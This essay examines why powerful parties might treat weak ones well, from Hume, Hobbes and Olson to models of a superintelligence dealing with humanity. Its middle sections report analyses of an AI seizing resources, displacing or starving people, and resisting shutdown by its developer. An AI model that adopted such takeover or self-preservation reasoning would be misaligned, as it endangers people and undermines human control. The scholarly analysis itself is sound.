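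In *Of Justice*, the section of the *Enquiry* that contains these examples, Hume then imagines a rational species living among human beings. Its members are so inferior in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and can never make their resentment felt, however badly people provoke them. Hume concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would have to surrender anything we wanted, and our compassion would be their only protection. He does not think this arrangement would count as a society, because a society requires some degree of equality.

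Hume says that animals are plainly too weak to resist humans. In many nations, he adds, men have reduced women to a similar slavery, but women can usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. On this account, women gain a share in the rights of society because they have some power.

Hume's remaining example is the European treatment of Native Americans. He shared the common European view of them as barbarous, yet he writes that the Europeans' superiority "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans had the same relation to Native Americans as people have to animals. He says the Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice, "and even of humanity".

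The word "imagine" suggests that Hume thought the Europeans were wrong about the relationship, but he does not explain why. If the reason is that Native Americans could resist, then on his theory Europeans stopped owing them justice once conquest was complete and they no longer could. Hume's evident discomfort suggests that he would not have welcomed this consequence, but nothing in the passage rules it out.

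Hume claims that justice rests on public utility, yet rules protecting the creatures' possessions would be extremely useful to the creatures. They are useless only to the people who would have to obey them. Hume can call such rules "totally useless" because he has already left the creatures out of the public, and he left them out because they are weak. This doesn't weaken the argument about self-interest, which concerns only the strong party's interest. But if the argument is meant to show what the creatures may claim, Hume assumes much of what he needs to prove.

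### Humanity as a separate source of duty

The economist Robert Sugden argues that reading the passage as permission to do anything to those who cannot resist misses half of Hume's moral theory. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) relies mainly on the earlier *Treatise*, in which Hume tries to explain moral feelings as a scientist would. On this view, a person has an obligation to act when people feel a certain kind of disapproval if that person fails to do so.

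These feelings have more than one cause. People naturally sympathise with those in distress, so they disapprove of someone who ignores a starving neighbour or neglects a child. Hume calls kindness to neighbours and care for children natural virtues. Justice needs a longer explanation, because no natural impulse leads people to respect property, its transfer by consent, or promises. Self-interest first leads them to establish these rules, since each person gains if everyone keeps them. Sympathy with the public interest then leads them to disapprove of anyone who breaks the rules, even someone who would gain by it.

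So when Hume denies the creatures justice, he denies them only what this second process produces. An obligation of humanity can have as much moral force as one of justice, and the law can enforce either. Sugden thinks Hume would have considered a father's duty to care for his children just as strict as the duty to repay a debt. Hume also wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to give the needy a share of his surplus. Sugden notes that the law in eighteenth-century Britain required each parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local property taxes, and suggests that Hume may have seen this as a legal form of the duty of humanity.

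This reading also fits the *Enquiry*, where Hume writes that we would be "bound" to give the creatures gentle usage. It makes his position much less harsh than Hobbes's. The smallholder has no claim in justice to the landowner's water, but other people can still blame the landowner for letting the crop die.

The indifferent landowner may remain unmoved. According to Hume, failing to relieve the miserable is immoral because it proves that a person lacks the natural sentiment of humanity. But the first premise is that the strong party lacks this sentiment. Hume would regard the landowner as vicious, but the same defect leaves them without the motive they ought to have. The Europeans in his own example abandoned humanity along with justice, so he knew that humanity does not reliably restrain the strong.

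### Those who fall outside mutual advantage

Later philosophers developed Hobbes's and Hume's ideas into the theory of justice as mutual advantage. On this theory, justice consists of rules that self-interested people follow because everyone who contributes gains from them. The theory is attractive because it gives people a reason to be just without assuming that they are kind, but it seems to exclude people who cannot contribute.

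David Gauthier, one of its leading modern defenders, accepted this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In a passage that Sugden quotes, Gauthier admits that his theory does not fully match conventional morality, and writes that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

Several critics have treated the admission as a refutation. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, traces the objection to Brian Barry, Allen Buchanan, G. A. Cohen and Martha Nussbaum. Their complaint is that a theory based on returning benefits leaves severely disabled people as objects of charity, when others owe them justice. Vanderschraaf later named it the Vulnerability Objection. He defines the vulnerable as those who cannot add to the cooperative surplus by their own efforts, and includes infants and old people with dementia. If a theory denies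 them all the benefits of justice, he writes, it is "no proper account of justice at all". (His own version of mutual advantage permits rules that protect them, but does not require such rules.)

Barry's further complaint concerned people who can contribute but cannot defend themselves. When one side is much more powerful, it can dominate the other instead of cooperating, so a fair bargain has to offer it at least as much as domination would. A theory that starts from such a bargain will approve of rules that most people find deeply unjust. Hume's creatures may be in this position, since he imagines them holding possessions that people covet and giving "servile obedience". They could be quite productive but have no way to withhold what they produce, like a smallholder whose vegetables the landowner can take.

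The objection's strength depends on what a theory of justice is for. Sugden replies that Hume was explaining why people feel bound by certain rules, and that it hardly matters whether protection for the vulnerable is called justice or humanity, as long as people regard it as obligatory. This defends Hume, who recognised both, but not the view that mutual advantage is the whole of morality, because that view has no other source of duty.

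Lister tries to keep reciprocity without excluding people who cannot reciprocate. He argues that the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. Someone who could contribute but refuses denies others that recognition, whereas a severely disabled person who cannot contribute does not. He concludes that the duty to share should depend on whether others would reciprocate if they could. He also thinks some duties do not depend on reciprocity, including the duties not to kill or torture and to save someone from starving or drowning when the rescuer would give up little.

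A smallholder who would gladly return a favour meets Lister's condition even with nothing to give. But the condition matters only to a landowner who already wants to live with the smallholder as an equal. Lister has changed reciprocity from a source of advantage into a principle of fairness, which removes the reason an indifferent landowner had to care about it.

### Motive and duty

On the theory that Glaucon describes, justice is only an agreement for mutual protection, so a person who needs no protection has no reason to be just and no duty to be just either. Hume treats motive and duty separately. In the *Treatise*, he distinguishes how people come to establish the rules of justice from why they call it virtuous to keep them.

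The argument that an unpunishable agent has no reason to be kind is only about motive. Someone can accept all of it and still believe that the landowner has a strict duty to open the gate. Concluding that agents may do as they like because no one can punish them requires another premise, such as Hobbes's view that people come under obligations to each other by giving up rights for their own safety.

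The Vulnerability Objection concerns duty, so it does not affect the argument about motive. Even if Barry and Nussbaum are right that people who can contribute nothing have full claims of justice, a strong party that cares nothing for them may still ignore those claims. If anything, the objection makes the problem worse, because it extends duties to the cases where self-interest gives the least reason to fulfil them.

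Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Vanderschraaf discusses the "reconciliation project", Gregory Kavka's name for the attempt to show that acting morally is compatible with rational self-interest. Kavka believed that most of his colleagues thought the project hopeless. A follower of Kant might also call it unnecessary, arguing that self-interest must not motivate a moral choice. Vanderschraaf sides with Hume, who held that we cannot expect people to obey a morality that requires them to act against their interests.

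Both positions leave the smallholder with a practical problem. Even if the neighbours are right to insist that the landowner ought to open the gate, a landowner who cares about neither the smallholder nor the duty will listen only if the neighbours' disapproval harms the landowner's own interests.

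## What a party that cannot punish can still offer

A smallholder who cannot punish the landowner for shutting the gate may still be able to offer something that makes opening it worthwhile, as with the vegetables. If the smallholder stops sending them, the landowner is no worse off than if the smallholder had never existed, whereas hurting someone in the ordinary sense means leaving them worse off than that. To make an offer, a party needs only something that the other side wants and cannot get on better terms elsewhere.

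The offer has to be conditional, because the vegetables give the landowner no reason to open the gate if they arrive anyway. It is also unclear what a very weak party could have that a very strong one would want. Economists have an answer that seems to apply even when the weaker party is worse at everything.

### Comparative advantage

Suppose the landowner and the smallholder each work their own land and can grow grain or vegetables.

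| | Sacks of grain in a day | Baskets of vegetables in a day | Grain given up for each basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landowner** | 6 | 3 | 2 sacks |
| **Smallholder** | 1 | 1 | 1 sack |

The landowner is better at growing both grain and vegetables. But the smallholder gives up less grain for each basket of vegetables, and so has what economists call a comparative advantage in vegetables. If they trade at one and a half sacks of grain a basket, each gains half a sack on every basket. This would hold even if the smallholder worked a hundred times more slowly, although there would be fewer baskets to trade.

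The smallholder grows one basket a day, so trade brings the landowner half a sack a day. If the landowner could seize the smallholding and graze sheep on it for a profit worth two sacks a day, seizing it would bring in four times as much as trading. The theory of comparative advantage is still correct, but it compares trading only with leaving each other alone, when both sides keep their land, and not with seizing the other side's land.

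In *The Sun is big*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) disputes the expectation that a superintelligence would trade with humanity. He writes that the arithmetic behind it assumes that "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". Horses went to glue factories after cars arrived because a horse's work does not always pay for its hay. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans, but the Native Americans' land could be worth more to them than the trade.

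Yudkowsky's main example is sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but that does not give him a reason to pay. To trade for the sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make from the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. A tiny c does not help meet the threshold δ ≥ c/b if b is even smaller than c.

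### Why people do not trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that the common objection to the hope of trading with AI, that people do not trade with ants, is misleading because ants could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, driving off other insects and carrying glue into small cracks. Grace guesses that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of food a day. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

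No one can get ants to work by attacking them, which would yield only their dirt and some crumbs. In Grace's view, people don't trade with ants because people can't tell ants what they want or that they would pay for it. An AI could tell people what it wants and that it would pay.

This is a good answer to the claim that the strong can take whatever the weak have to offer. It does not answer Yudkowsky, because a worker can be useful and still be worth less than the space and food they use. Ants eat little and live mostly in places that nobody else wants. Grace also accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. One service on her list would remain even then. Ants could leave a house and save the owner the trouble of killing them, and any party with nothing else to offer can likewise offer to get out of the way, if it has somewhere to go.

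### A ruler who takes only part

A party that can take things by force may still do better by leaving some of them. The economist Mancur Olson began *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) with a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed people and moved on.

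Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so his victims have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit", who controls a territory and keeps other thieves out, can collect again next year. He takes only part of what people produce, because they would produce less if he took more.

Suppose the people produce 100(1 − t) a year when the ruler takes a share t. The ruler then collects 100t(1 − t).

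| Share taken (t) | Output | Ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best rate for the ruler is one half, which brings in 25. At that rate the ruler also receives half of any increase in output, so the ruler has a reason to pay for some improvements. A ditch that costs 4 and raises output by 10 brings the ruler 5, so the ruler digs it. If the ditch would raise output by only 6, the ruler would get back 3 and would not dig it, even though it is worth more than it costs. Olson says such a ruler resembles a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, not a wolf.

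The ruler must also care about the future. Seizing a whole harvest would bring in 50 at once, but if people then stopped producing permanently, the ruler would lose 25 in every later year. Restraint is in the ruler's interest if δ is at least one half. Olson points to the many monarchs who confiscated property, refused to repay loans or debased the coinage because they thought only of the next few years. He suggests that subjects had good reason to mean it when they wished the king a long life.

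Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which does not fit Stalin or Mao, though both ruled one country for decades. A long reign therefore protects people only if the ruler wants what they produce more than anything to be gained by harming them.

### When the ruler does better without the people

Now suppose the same land and water would yield the ruler 40 a year with the people gone. The best tax brings in only 25, so a self-interested ruler has a reason to displace them, even though the land produces more with them on it (50 rather than 40).

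The change also raises the ruler's minmax payoff. The people could once hold the ruler to 0 by producing nothing, but a ruler who can work the land without them is guaranteed 40. Any lasting arrangement must give the ruler at least 40, and no tax rate gives the ruler that much.

A fixed rent might prevent displacement. If the people paid 45 a year and kept everything else, they would have the same incentive to work as if there were no tax. They would produce 100 and keep 55, and both sides would prefer this to displacement. But at harvest time the ruler could seize the whole 100, then remove the people and make 40 a year. Keeping the bargain is better for the ruler only if δ is at least 55/60, or about 0.92. The people would also have to believe the ruler was that patient, and Olson argues that nobody can fully trust an autocrat's promise, because no court can overrule an autocrat. People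 may therefore lose land they could have afforded to rent.

A ruler's patience can also hurt the people on the land. Suppose clearing them off costs 100 and brings in an extra 15 a year from then on. A ruler with a δ above 0.85 will pay to remove them, while a less patient one will leave them alone.

### The same model applied to a superintelligence

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson begins with people who can defend themselves and then makes their position steadily worse.

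At first, a government can punish the machine for stealing. The machine trades instead of stealing as long as punishing a theft would hurt people less than tolerating it. Otherwise, the threat of punishment isn't credible.

Thompson then makes the machine too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. People can move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory if the local machine takes everything, so it takes less to keep them there. In the next version people cannot leave, and the machine taxes them for Olson's reason. The same condition applies in both versions. Let S be what the machine gets by seizing everything once, T what it gets each round by taking only part, and s what it gets in each round after a seizure. Restraint pays if

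δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

For Olson's ruler, S is 50, T is 25 and s is 0, which again gives one half. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan. That is plausible but not certain, since an agent could last forever and still care mostly about the present, or could expect a rival to replace it soon.

In the bleakest version, the machine deals with people only once and has no future income to protect. For this case, Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the machine wants more, it has to pay in advance. People then deliver the zinc, because otherwise the machine will take what little they have to recover the debt. The machine must be somewhat patient, since it has to wait for delivery. If the zinc is worth 10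 to it and ignoring people is worth 8, it will pay in advance only if it values later zinc at least 80% as much as zinc now.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people cannot punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine is impatient. But the machine in his model can only trade with people, take from them or ignore them. It cannot remove them and use their land and energy itself. If it could, s would include what it could produce without them. With the ruler's figures, s becomes 40 and the right-hand side becomes 25/10, or 2.5. No δ is that high, so taxing people is never the better choice, however patient the machine is.

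Thompson gives a reason the machine might want people to keep producing. Even if it could make zinc more efficiently than people can, its processing power might be more useful for harder problems. This is comparative advantage again, and it leaves open whether people produce enough to justify the resources they use.

### Whether withholding is retaliation

Thompson writes that people who withhold future output can "punish the ASI ex ante", meaning before the artificial superintelligence (ASI) has done anything. This is still retaliation in the broad sense, because people withhold the zinc if the machine doesn't pay. It therefore doesn't show how to influence an agent that no one can retaliate against.

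The same is true of people who work less when taxes rise. They may not intend to punish the ruler, but the ruler still ends up with less because it taxed them too much.

Offering a reward is consistent with the argument that an agent beyond all retaliation has no reason to be kind, but it shows that fewer agents are beyond retaliation than one might think. The argument's fourth premise, that no one can make the strong party worse off, is false of any agent that wants something others will produce only if it treats them well.

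### Legal rights and trade with AI

Even when two parties could both gain from trade, each needs some assurance that the other will deliver. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law denies AI systems this assurance. An AI is its developer's property, and it cannot own what it earns, enforce a contract or sue anyone who destroys it. If it has goals of its own, the developer has a reason to shut it down, and it has a reason to resist.

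Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI. Each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power, and later make another such deal. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Each side must still expect the other to cooperate, since attacking remains the best response to an attack. They think granting the rights would also encourage that expectation, by signalling that humans intend to trade.

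They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. This is true only if the parties are extremely patient. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a δ of 0.99, it is worth 300. A long future of small gains may therefore not outweigh a large prize today, although these numbers are only illustrative, and larger or more frequent exchanges would make the requirement easier to meet.

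Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which might defeat humanity but would run a real risk of losing. Such an AI has something to fear, so it is not an agent that no one can punish. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win with almost no losses and had no use for human work.

Salib and Goldstein think a very capable AI might go on needing human work for a long time. Their example is an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It could run robots to maintain its servers, but this would use computing power it would rather spend on primes, so it hires people. If it were short of energy instead, hiring people would make no sense, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

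They suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. Yudkowsky expects that at least some superintelligences will always have a use for more energy. If he is right, their shortage would never end. People's safety therefore depends largely on whether the AI runs short of something they need to live. Even if it lacks only chips, people may not be safe for long, because making more chips also takes energy and land.

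### Self-interested restraint and benevolence

A ruler who could seize a harvest of 50 but takes only 25 accepts a loss that year, and the people benefit. The ruler is benevolent in that limited sense, but expects to gain more later. Thompson does not claim that his machine is kind. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker rather than their benevolence. He also applies the model to slavery, where the machine would feed and educate its slaves if that made them more productive.

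This kind of restraint extends only as far as it benefits the ruler. The ruler has no reason to leave anything for people who are too old or ill to work, unless supporting them keeps others working. It would also take 80% if it found a way to do so without reducing output.

Kindness would make a difference once the ruler could get 40 without the people. Suppose the ruler adds a fraction w of what the people keep to its own payoff, and that they get nothing if it removes them. When w is 0.375, the ruler's best tax rate falls to 20%. It collects 16 and the people keep 64, which adds 24 to the ruler's payoff. The total is 40, the same as it could get by removing them. If w is any higher, the ruler will let them stay, although it collects less than half of what the land would yield without them.

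## Punishment by third parties

Trade protects only people who have something the strong party wants. A smallholder with no vegetables has nothing to withhold, but the landowner probably also deals with neighbours, who buy wool, lend tools and help put out fires. Under indirect reciprocity, the neighbours would stop doing these things for a landowner who let a crop die, so the smallholder's weakness would matter much less.

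Suppose the landowner gains 4 a week from these dealings, and the neighbours would end them for good if the gate stayed shut. Opening the gate every week leaves the landowner with 3 a week. Shutting it brings in 4 this week and nothing afterward. The condition is still δ ≥ c/b, but b is now the weekly gain the neighbours would withhold, so the threshold is one quarter even though the smallholder supplies nothing. This result depends on whether the neighbours would really end the dealings.

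### Hobbes's Foole

The classic argument that they would comes from *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Hobbes holds that reason requires people to keep their covenants, or binding agreements. A character he calls the Foole asks why anyone should do so once the other side has done its part. The Foole already has what the agreement promised him, so doing his own part would only leave him worse off.

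The Foole accepts that people call it unjust to break faith. He doubts that injustice is always unreasonable for someone looking after his own good, especially when the gain would let him neglect "the power of other men". His example is seizing a kingdom by unjust violence, "when it is impossible to receive hurt by it". He is thinking of someone who becomes powerful by breaking faith.

Hobbes first replies that a lucky outcome does not make an act reasonable if anyone could have foreseen that it would probably destroy the person who did it. He then argues that, without a common power to keep order, nobody can survive by strength or wit alone, so everyone needs confederates, who expect to defend one another. A man who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others will let him into their society, or keep him there, only by mistake, and he cannot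 count on their mistakes. If they shut him out, he perishes. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and if he does win it, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

Hobbes's advice is for someone still subject to the power of others. He thinks it foolish to gamble on escaping that power, but he gives no reason for someone who has already escaped it to keep agreements. His reply also applies best to people who break agreements openly, since others can hardly shut out a man if they do not know what he did.

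### Cooperating with the innocent and refusing the guilty

Vanderschraaf restates the reply as a rule for a community whose members meet in changing pairs. If both members of a pair perform, each gets 1. If one performs and the other cheats, the cheater gets 1 + g and the one who performed loses something. If neither performs, both get 0. Anyone who has cheated an innocent partner is guilty, and the rule is to perform with the innocent and refuse the guilty.

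If everyone else follows the rule, the whole community retaliates permanently against a cheat, and honesty is at least as good as cheating if δ ≥ g/(1 + g). This threshold is 0.5 when cheating doubles the payoff from a meeting (g = 1) and 0.9 when it multiplies the payoff by ten (g = 9).

The rule covers broken agreements, and the landowner has promised the smallholder nothing. Neighbours could still apply it to someone who keeps a gate shut in a drought, if they agreed to count that as an offence.

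An earlier version of the model, in *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf, 2007), includes the option of a boycott, in which a member refuses to deal and both sides get 0. Hobbes and Hume expected people to shun cheats, not to cheat them in return. Boycotts are also easier to interpret. An onlooker may be unable to tell cheating as punishment from cheating as an offence, but if members punish only by refusing to deal, all cheating is an offence.

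Joining a boycott can be expensive. A neighbour who refuses to buy the landowner's wool may have to pay more for it elsewhere, and a rich landowner is likely to be the hardest partner to give up. Vanderschraaf proposes counting anyone who cooperates with a guilty member as guilty too. A neighbour who kept trading with the landowner would then lose everyone else's trust.

The members must also expect the community to last, or future dealings will be worth too little to protect. Vanderschraaf reports an objection by Gregory Kavka and Brian Skyrms. If it is common knowledge that nobody will live to make a millionth agreement (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on), rational members can reason backward from the millionth agreement, as players do from a known last round, and none will keep even the first.

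Under a rule that never forgives, mistakes would eventually make everyone guilty. Sugden proposed a milder rule, under which offenders regain innocence by performing a set number of times after the offence, even though their partners refuse them in the meantime. He proved that this rule can also be an equilibrium if the members are patient enough.

### Records and false accusations

People can't follow a rule for treating the guilty unless they know who is guilty. In his model of community enforcement, the economist Michihiro Kandori assumed that members show each other accurate credentials when they meet, much as a customer shows a merchant a credit card. Vanderschraaf points out that Kandori did not consider forged credentials.

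Third parties might instead learn whom to punish through gossip. Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria simulated a community whose members exchanged blacklists of known cheats whenever they met. Over time, members who cooperated only with the innocent did better than the cheats. But everyone in the simulation told the truth. When Vanderschraaf let cheats add their own victims to their blacklists, the cheats did better than the honest members. Members who were following the rule as well as they could began to punish the victims because they believed the lists.

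He concluded that a community cannot effectively deter cheats through private communication alone. It needs institutions that make the facts common knowledge. Credit bureaus do this for lenders and merchants, who can refuse a bad risk without having met the person. The system works only while most reports are accurate.

Mistaken punishment is a particular problem for a weak party. The landowner may be better known than the smallholder and more widely believed. If the landowner falsely says that the smallholder damaged the gate and stole water at night, conscientious neighbours may shun the smallholder. Punishing more determinedly would then do the smallholder more harm.

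Even with accurate records, the neighbours may not enforce a rule that protects the weak. Vanderschraaf proves that the threat of a general boycott can sustain very unequal arrangements. A member who gets u from each meeting, where u is at most 1, will keep to the arrangement if δ ≥ (1 + g − u)/(1 + g). If g is 1, a member who gets 1 from each meeting needs a δ of at least 0.5, and one who gets 0.1 needs at least 0.95. A patient person may therefore accept very poor terms if the alternative is exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson with the more general point that people's willingness to punish can stabilise almost any norm. For example, landowners with smallholders of their own might shun a neighbour for opening the gate.

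### The Invisible Foole

An offender may also be able to hide. Vanderschraaf gives the Foole the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, and adds the power to look like someone else. This "Invisible Foole" can make an agreement disguised as another person, take the benefit and vanish when it is his turn to perform. He cares only about goods such as money and labour, so he ignores any warning about the state of his soul. A masked robber on a dark street or a thief with a stolen card number is in a fairly similar position.

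The Invisible Foole's neighbours blame the person he impersonated. Under the milder rule, that innocent person must clear their name by doing their part for a partner who gives nothing back.

Vanderschraaf's first answer is that concealment may fail, because the ring could get lost or stop working. Suppose the community forgives ordinary offenders after they make amends, but permanently refuses to deal with anyone it discovers to have cheated with the ring. Its members have some reason to be this harsh, because ring users are dangerous partners and cause others to punish innocent people. Vanderschraaf shows that the Invisible Foole does better by being honest if the members' discount factors and the chance in each period that the community discovers who has used the ring are high enough.

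A simplified calculation shows roughly how high q must be. Suppose cheating raises the payoff from a meeting from 1 to 2, and anyone who has used the ring faces the same chance q of discovery in every period, even after giving it up. Someone who has used it once may as well continue, getting 2 each period until discovery and nothing afterward. Cheating is then worth 2/(1 − δ(1 − q)), while honesty is worth 1/(1 − δ).

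When δ is 0.9, honesty is worth 10. Cheating is worth about 13.8 if q is 5% and about 7.1 if q is 20%, and the two are equal when q is about 11%. When δ is 0.99, a 1% chance of discovery in each period is almost enough to deter cheating. A small risk deters a patient offender more because the risk recurs and the offender cares more about future losses.

Discovery deters only because exclusion follows it. A landowner who needs nothing from the neighbours could admit everything and be no worse off.

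### The Melians' warning

To support the first answer, Vanderschraaf cites a warning from the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC an Athenian fleet came to the small island of Melos, which had tried to stay neutral, and demanded that it submit. According to the historian Thucydides, in a translation published online by Fordham University, the Athenians refused to discuss justice, which they said was "only in question between equals in power". The Melians therefore had to argue from Athenian interests.

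The Melians said that Athens should not destroy a protection that everyone shared, the right of people in danger to appeal to what is fair. They said Athens might need it one day, because its fall would be "a signal for the heaviest vengeance". They added that attacking a neutral island would make enemies of all the other neutrals, who would expect to be attacked next.

The Athenians answered that they were content to risk losing their empire. They said a rival power like Sparta was less terrible to the defeated than subjects who overthrew their own rulers. They were not much worried about the neutral cities on the mainland, and were more afraid of islanders and their own subjects, who would take friendship with Melos as a sign of weakness.

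The Athenians were also thinking about third parties, and this made them harsher. A strong party has a reason to be seen treating the weak well if it depends on other people's trust, but it may have a reason to be seen treating them badly if it rules by fear. We can't tell which reason will matter more just from knowing that others are watching.

The Melians also hoped for help from Sparta, which had founded their colony. The Athenians replied that the Spartans were unlikely to risk crossing to an island while Athens controlled the sea. Thucydides records no rescue. Melos surrendered after a siege, and the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves, and later sent five hundred colonists there.

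The Melians were only partly right, although Vanderschraaf writes that they were eventually proved right. Athens lost control of the sea in 405 BC, and hunger then forced it to surrender. The historian Xenophon, translated in Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens*, reports that Corinth, Thebes and other states wanted to destroy the city. The Spartans refused to enslave a city that had done so much for Greece when Greece was in its greatest danger. They made the Athenians pull down their long walls, give up all but twelve ships and follow Sparta in war, but did not treat them as the Athenians had treated the Melians.

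Athens did come to need mercy, as the Melians had warned, and it got some despite what it had done to them. According to Xenophon, Sparta showed mercy to repay an old service, so reciprocity also protected the offender. Vanderschraaf himself calls historical examples of this kind thin, anecdotal evidence that communities would develop such severe rules.

### Distrust that spreads

An Invisible Foole might be certain that nobody will find him out. Vanderschraaf answers that the Foole could still suffer, because his victims may stop trusting anyone.

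In this version, all members begin by following the forgiving rule. Each time a member is cheated, they keep following the rule with probability p. Otherwise they lose patience and never perform for anyone again. Members who have lost patience cheat others, some of whom then lose patience too, so distrust can spread even if the Invisible Foole never cheats again. If it spreads far enough, nobody performs, and he has no one left to exploit.

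Suppose each victim of a hidden offence has a one in ten chance of losing patience and ceasing to cooperate. After ten offences against different people, the chance that all of them still cooperate is about 35%, and after forty-four it is below 1%. An offender who expects to live among these people for a long time should not count on their patience. Vanderschraaf shows that if the discount factors are high enough, the Invisible Foole does better by never offending.

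This answer works where the first one fails because the community never has to identify the offender. But the punishment falls on everyone, including the original victims, and an honest mistake could start the same collapse. The punishment also deters only an offender who depends on other people's cooperation. The Invisible Foole does, since he needs people to keep making agreements that he can break. A strong party that can provide for itself might lose nothing if its neighbours stopped trusting each other.

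Vanderschraaf calls both answers inconclusive, as he does Hobbes's reply to the original Foole. The Invisible Foole has no reason to assume in advance that the people he meets will follow such punitive rules. If they do, he should be honest even with the ring, but if they are more forgiving or do not punish, cheating may be rational. Vanderschraaf claims only that even someone with the ring can have a self-interested reason to be just, which Plato seems to have denied.

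### Avoiding the strong

People do not have to agree on a punishment if each of them can stay away from the offender. In Foley and colleagues' model, bullies lost power when others avoided them. The team also simulated populations in which each individual's rank was fixed. In every round, each of twenty individuals visits another, and the two compete for something worth 1. Each can either yield or be aggressive. The table gives the payoffs to the individual who chooses the row.

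| | Other yields | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Be aggressive** | 1 | f if higher in rank, 0 if lower |

The higher-ranked individual wins every fight, and f is the value of winning after subtracting the damage. Foley and colleagues varied f from 0 to 1. The individuals learn over a million rounds by repeating choices that have brought high rewards. At first they meet at random.

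When f is low, the population settles on a convention that avoids fights. Either hosts are aggressive and visitors yield, or the reverse. Even the strongest individual follows it, because yielding to an aggressive opponent brings 0.4, which is more than fighting and winning brings. Once f reaches 0.4, aggression is at least as good as yielding whatever the opponent does, and the strongest individual stops following the convention.

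As f rises, constant aggression becomes the best choice for more individuals. It is the best choice only for those whose chance of outranking a random opponent, multiplied by f, exceeds 0.4. By the formula in the supplement to Foley and colleagues, the top seven individuals meet this condition when f is 0.6. In the simulations, the convention collapsed completely when f was about 0.7, with the top half of the population always aggressive and the bottom half always yielding.

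The strongest individual in this model would win any fight, and it respects the convention only because fighting would leave it worse off. A weak party that is certain to lose may therefore still get decent treatment if it can make the strong party worse off for having fought. It loses this protection when the strong party learns to win without ending up worse off.

When individuals could also learn whom to visit, the convention survived at every value of f. A few top-ranked individuals, never more than about a fifth of the population, were still aggressive both at home and away, but others learned not to visit them. Low-ranking individuals got higher total payoffs than high-ranking ones because they received far more visitors.

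Partner choice did not make the strongest individual kinder, though. Hosts in the model cannot turn visitors away, and in the convention that survived, visitors are aggressive and hosts yield. So a bully who visited others still took the prize and left the host with 0.4. When others avoided the bully, it lost only what it would have gained from receiving visitors. Avoidance mainly protected the others' dealings with each other, by keeping them out of fights they would lose.

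Foley and colleagues note that bullies are a greater problem when individuals cannot choose their partners, and they assume in their model that bullies cannot obstruct that choice. The smallholder is badly placed in both respects. The neighbours can buy their wool elsewhere, but the smallholder cannot move the farm to another stream.

### Why outsiders would defend the weak

The remaining difficulty is that the neighbours may have no motive to punish the landowner. Hobbes's confederates punish a covenant-breaker because each relies on the others' help and does not want a traitor nearby. A smallholder who cannot add to anyone's defence is not much use as a confederate. If the landowner mistreats only people who cannot retaliate, and deals honestly with everyone else, self-interested neighbours may conclude that they are in no danger. Even if they know what happened to the crop, they could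 still have no reason to give up a good customer.

Fear may also keep bystanders from punishing. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* reports that weak players were less likely to punish strong partners, while strong players preferred to punish weak ones. Those players were responding to their own partners, not defending someone else, so the result is only indirect evidence about bystanders. But a bystander who fears the landowner has the same reason to hold back, and has no injury of their own to motivate punishment.

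Some neighbours will punish the landowner anyway. They may care about the smallholder or want to keep buying the smallholder's barley. They may also belong to a community that shuns anyone who ignores an offence against its weakest members. The neighbours' concern may then lead even a landowner who cares about nobody to open the gate.

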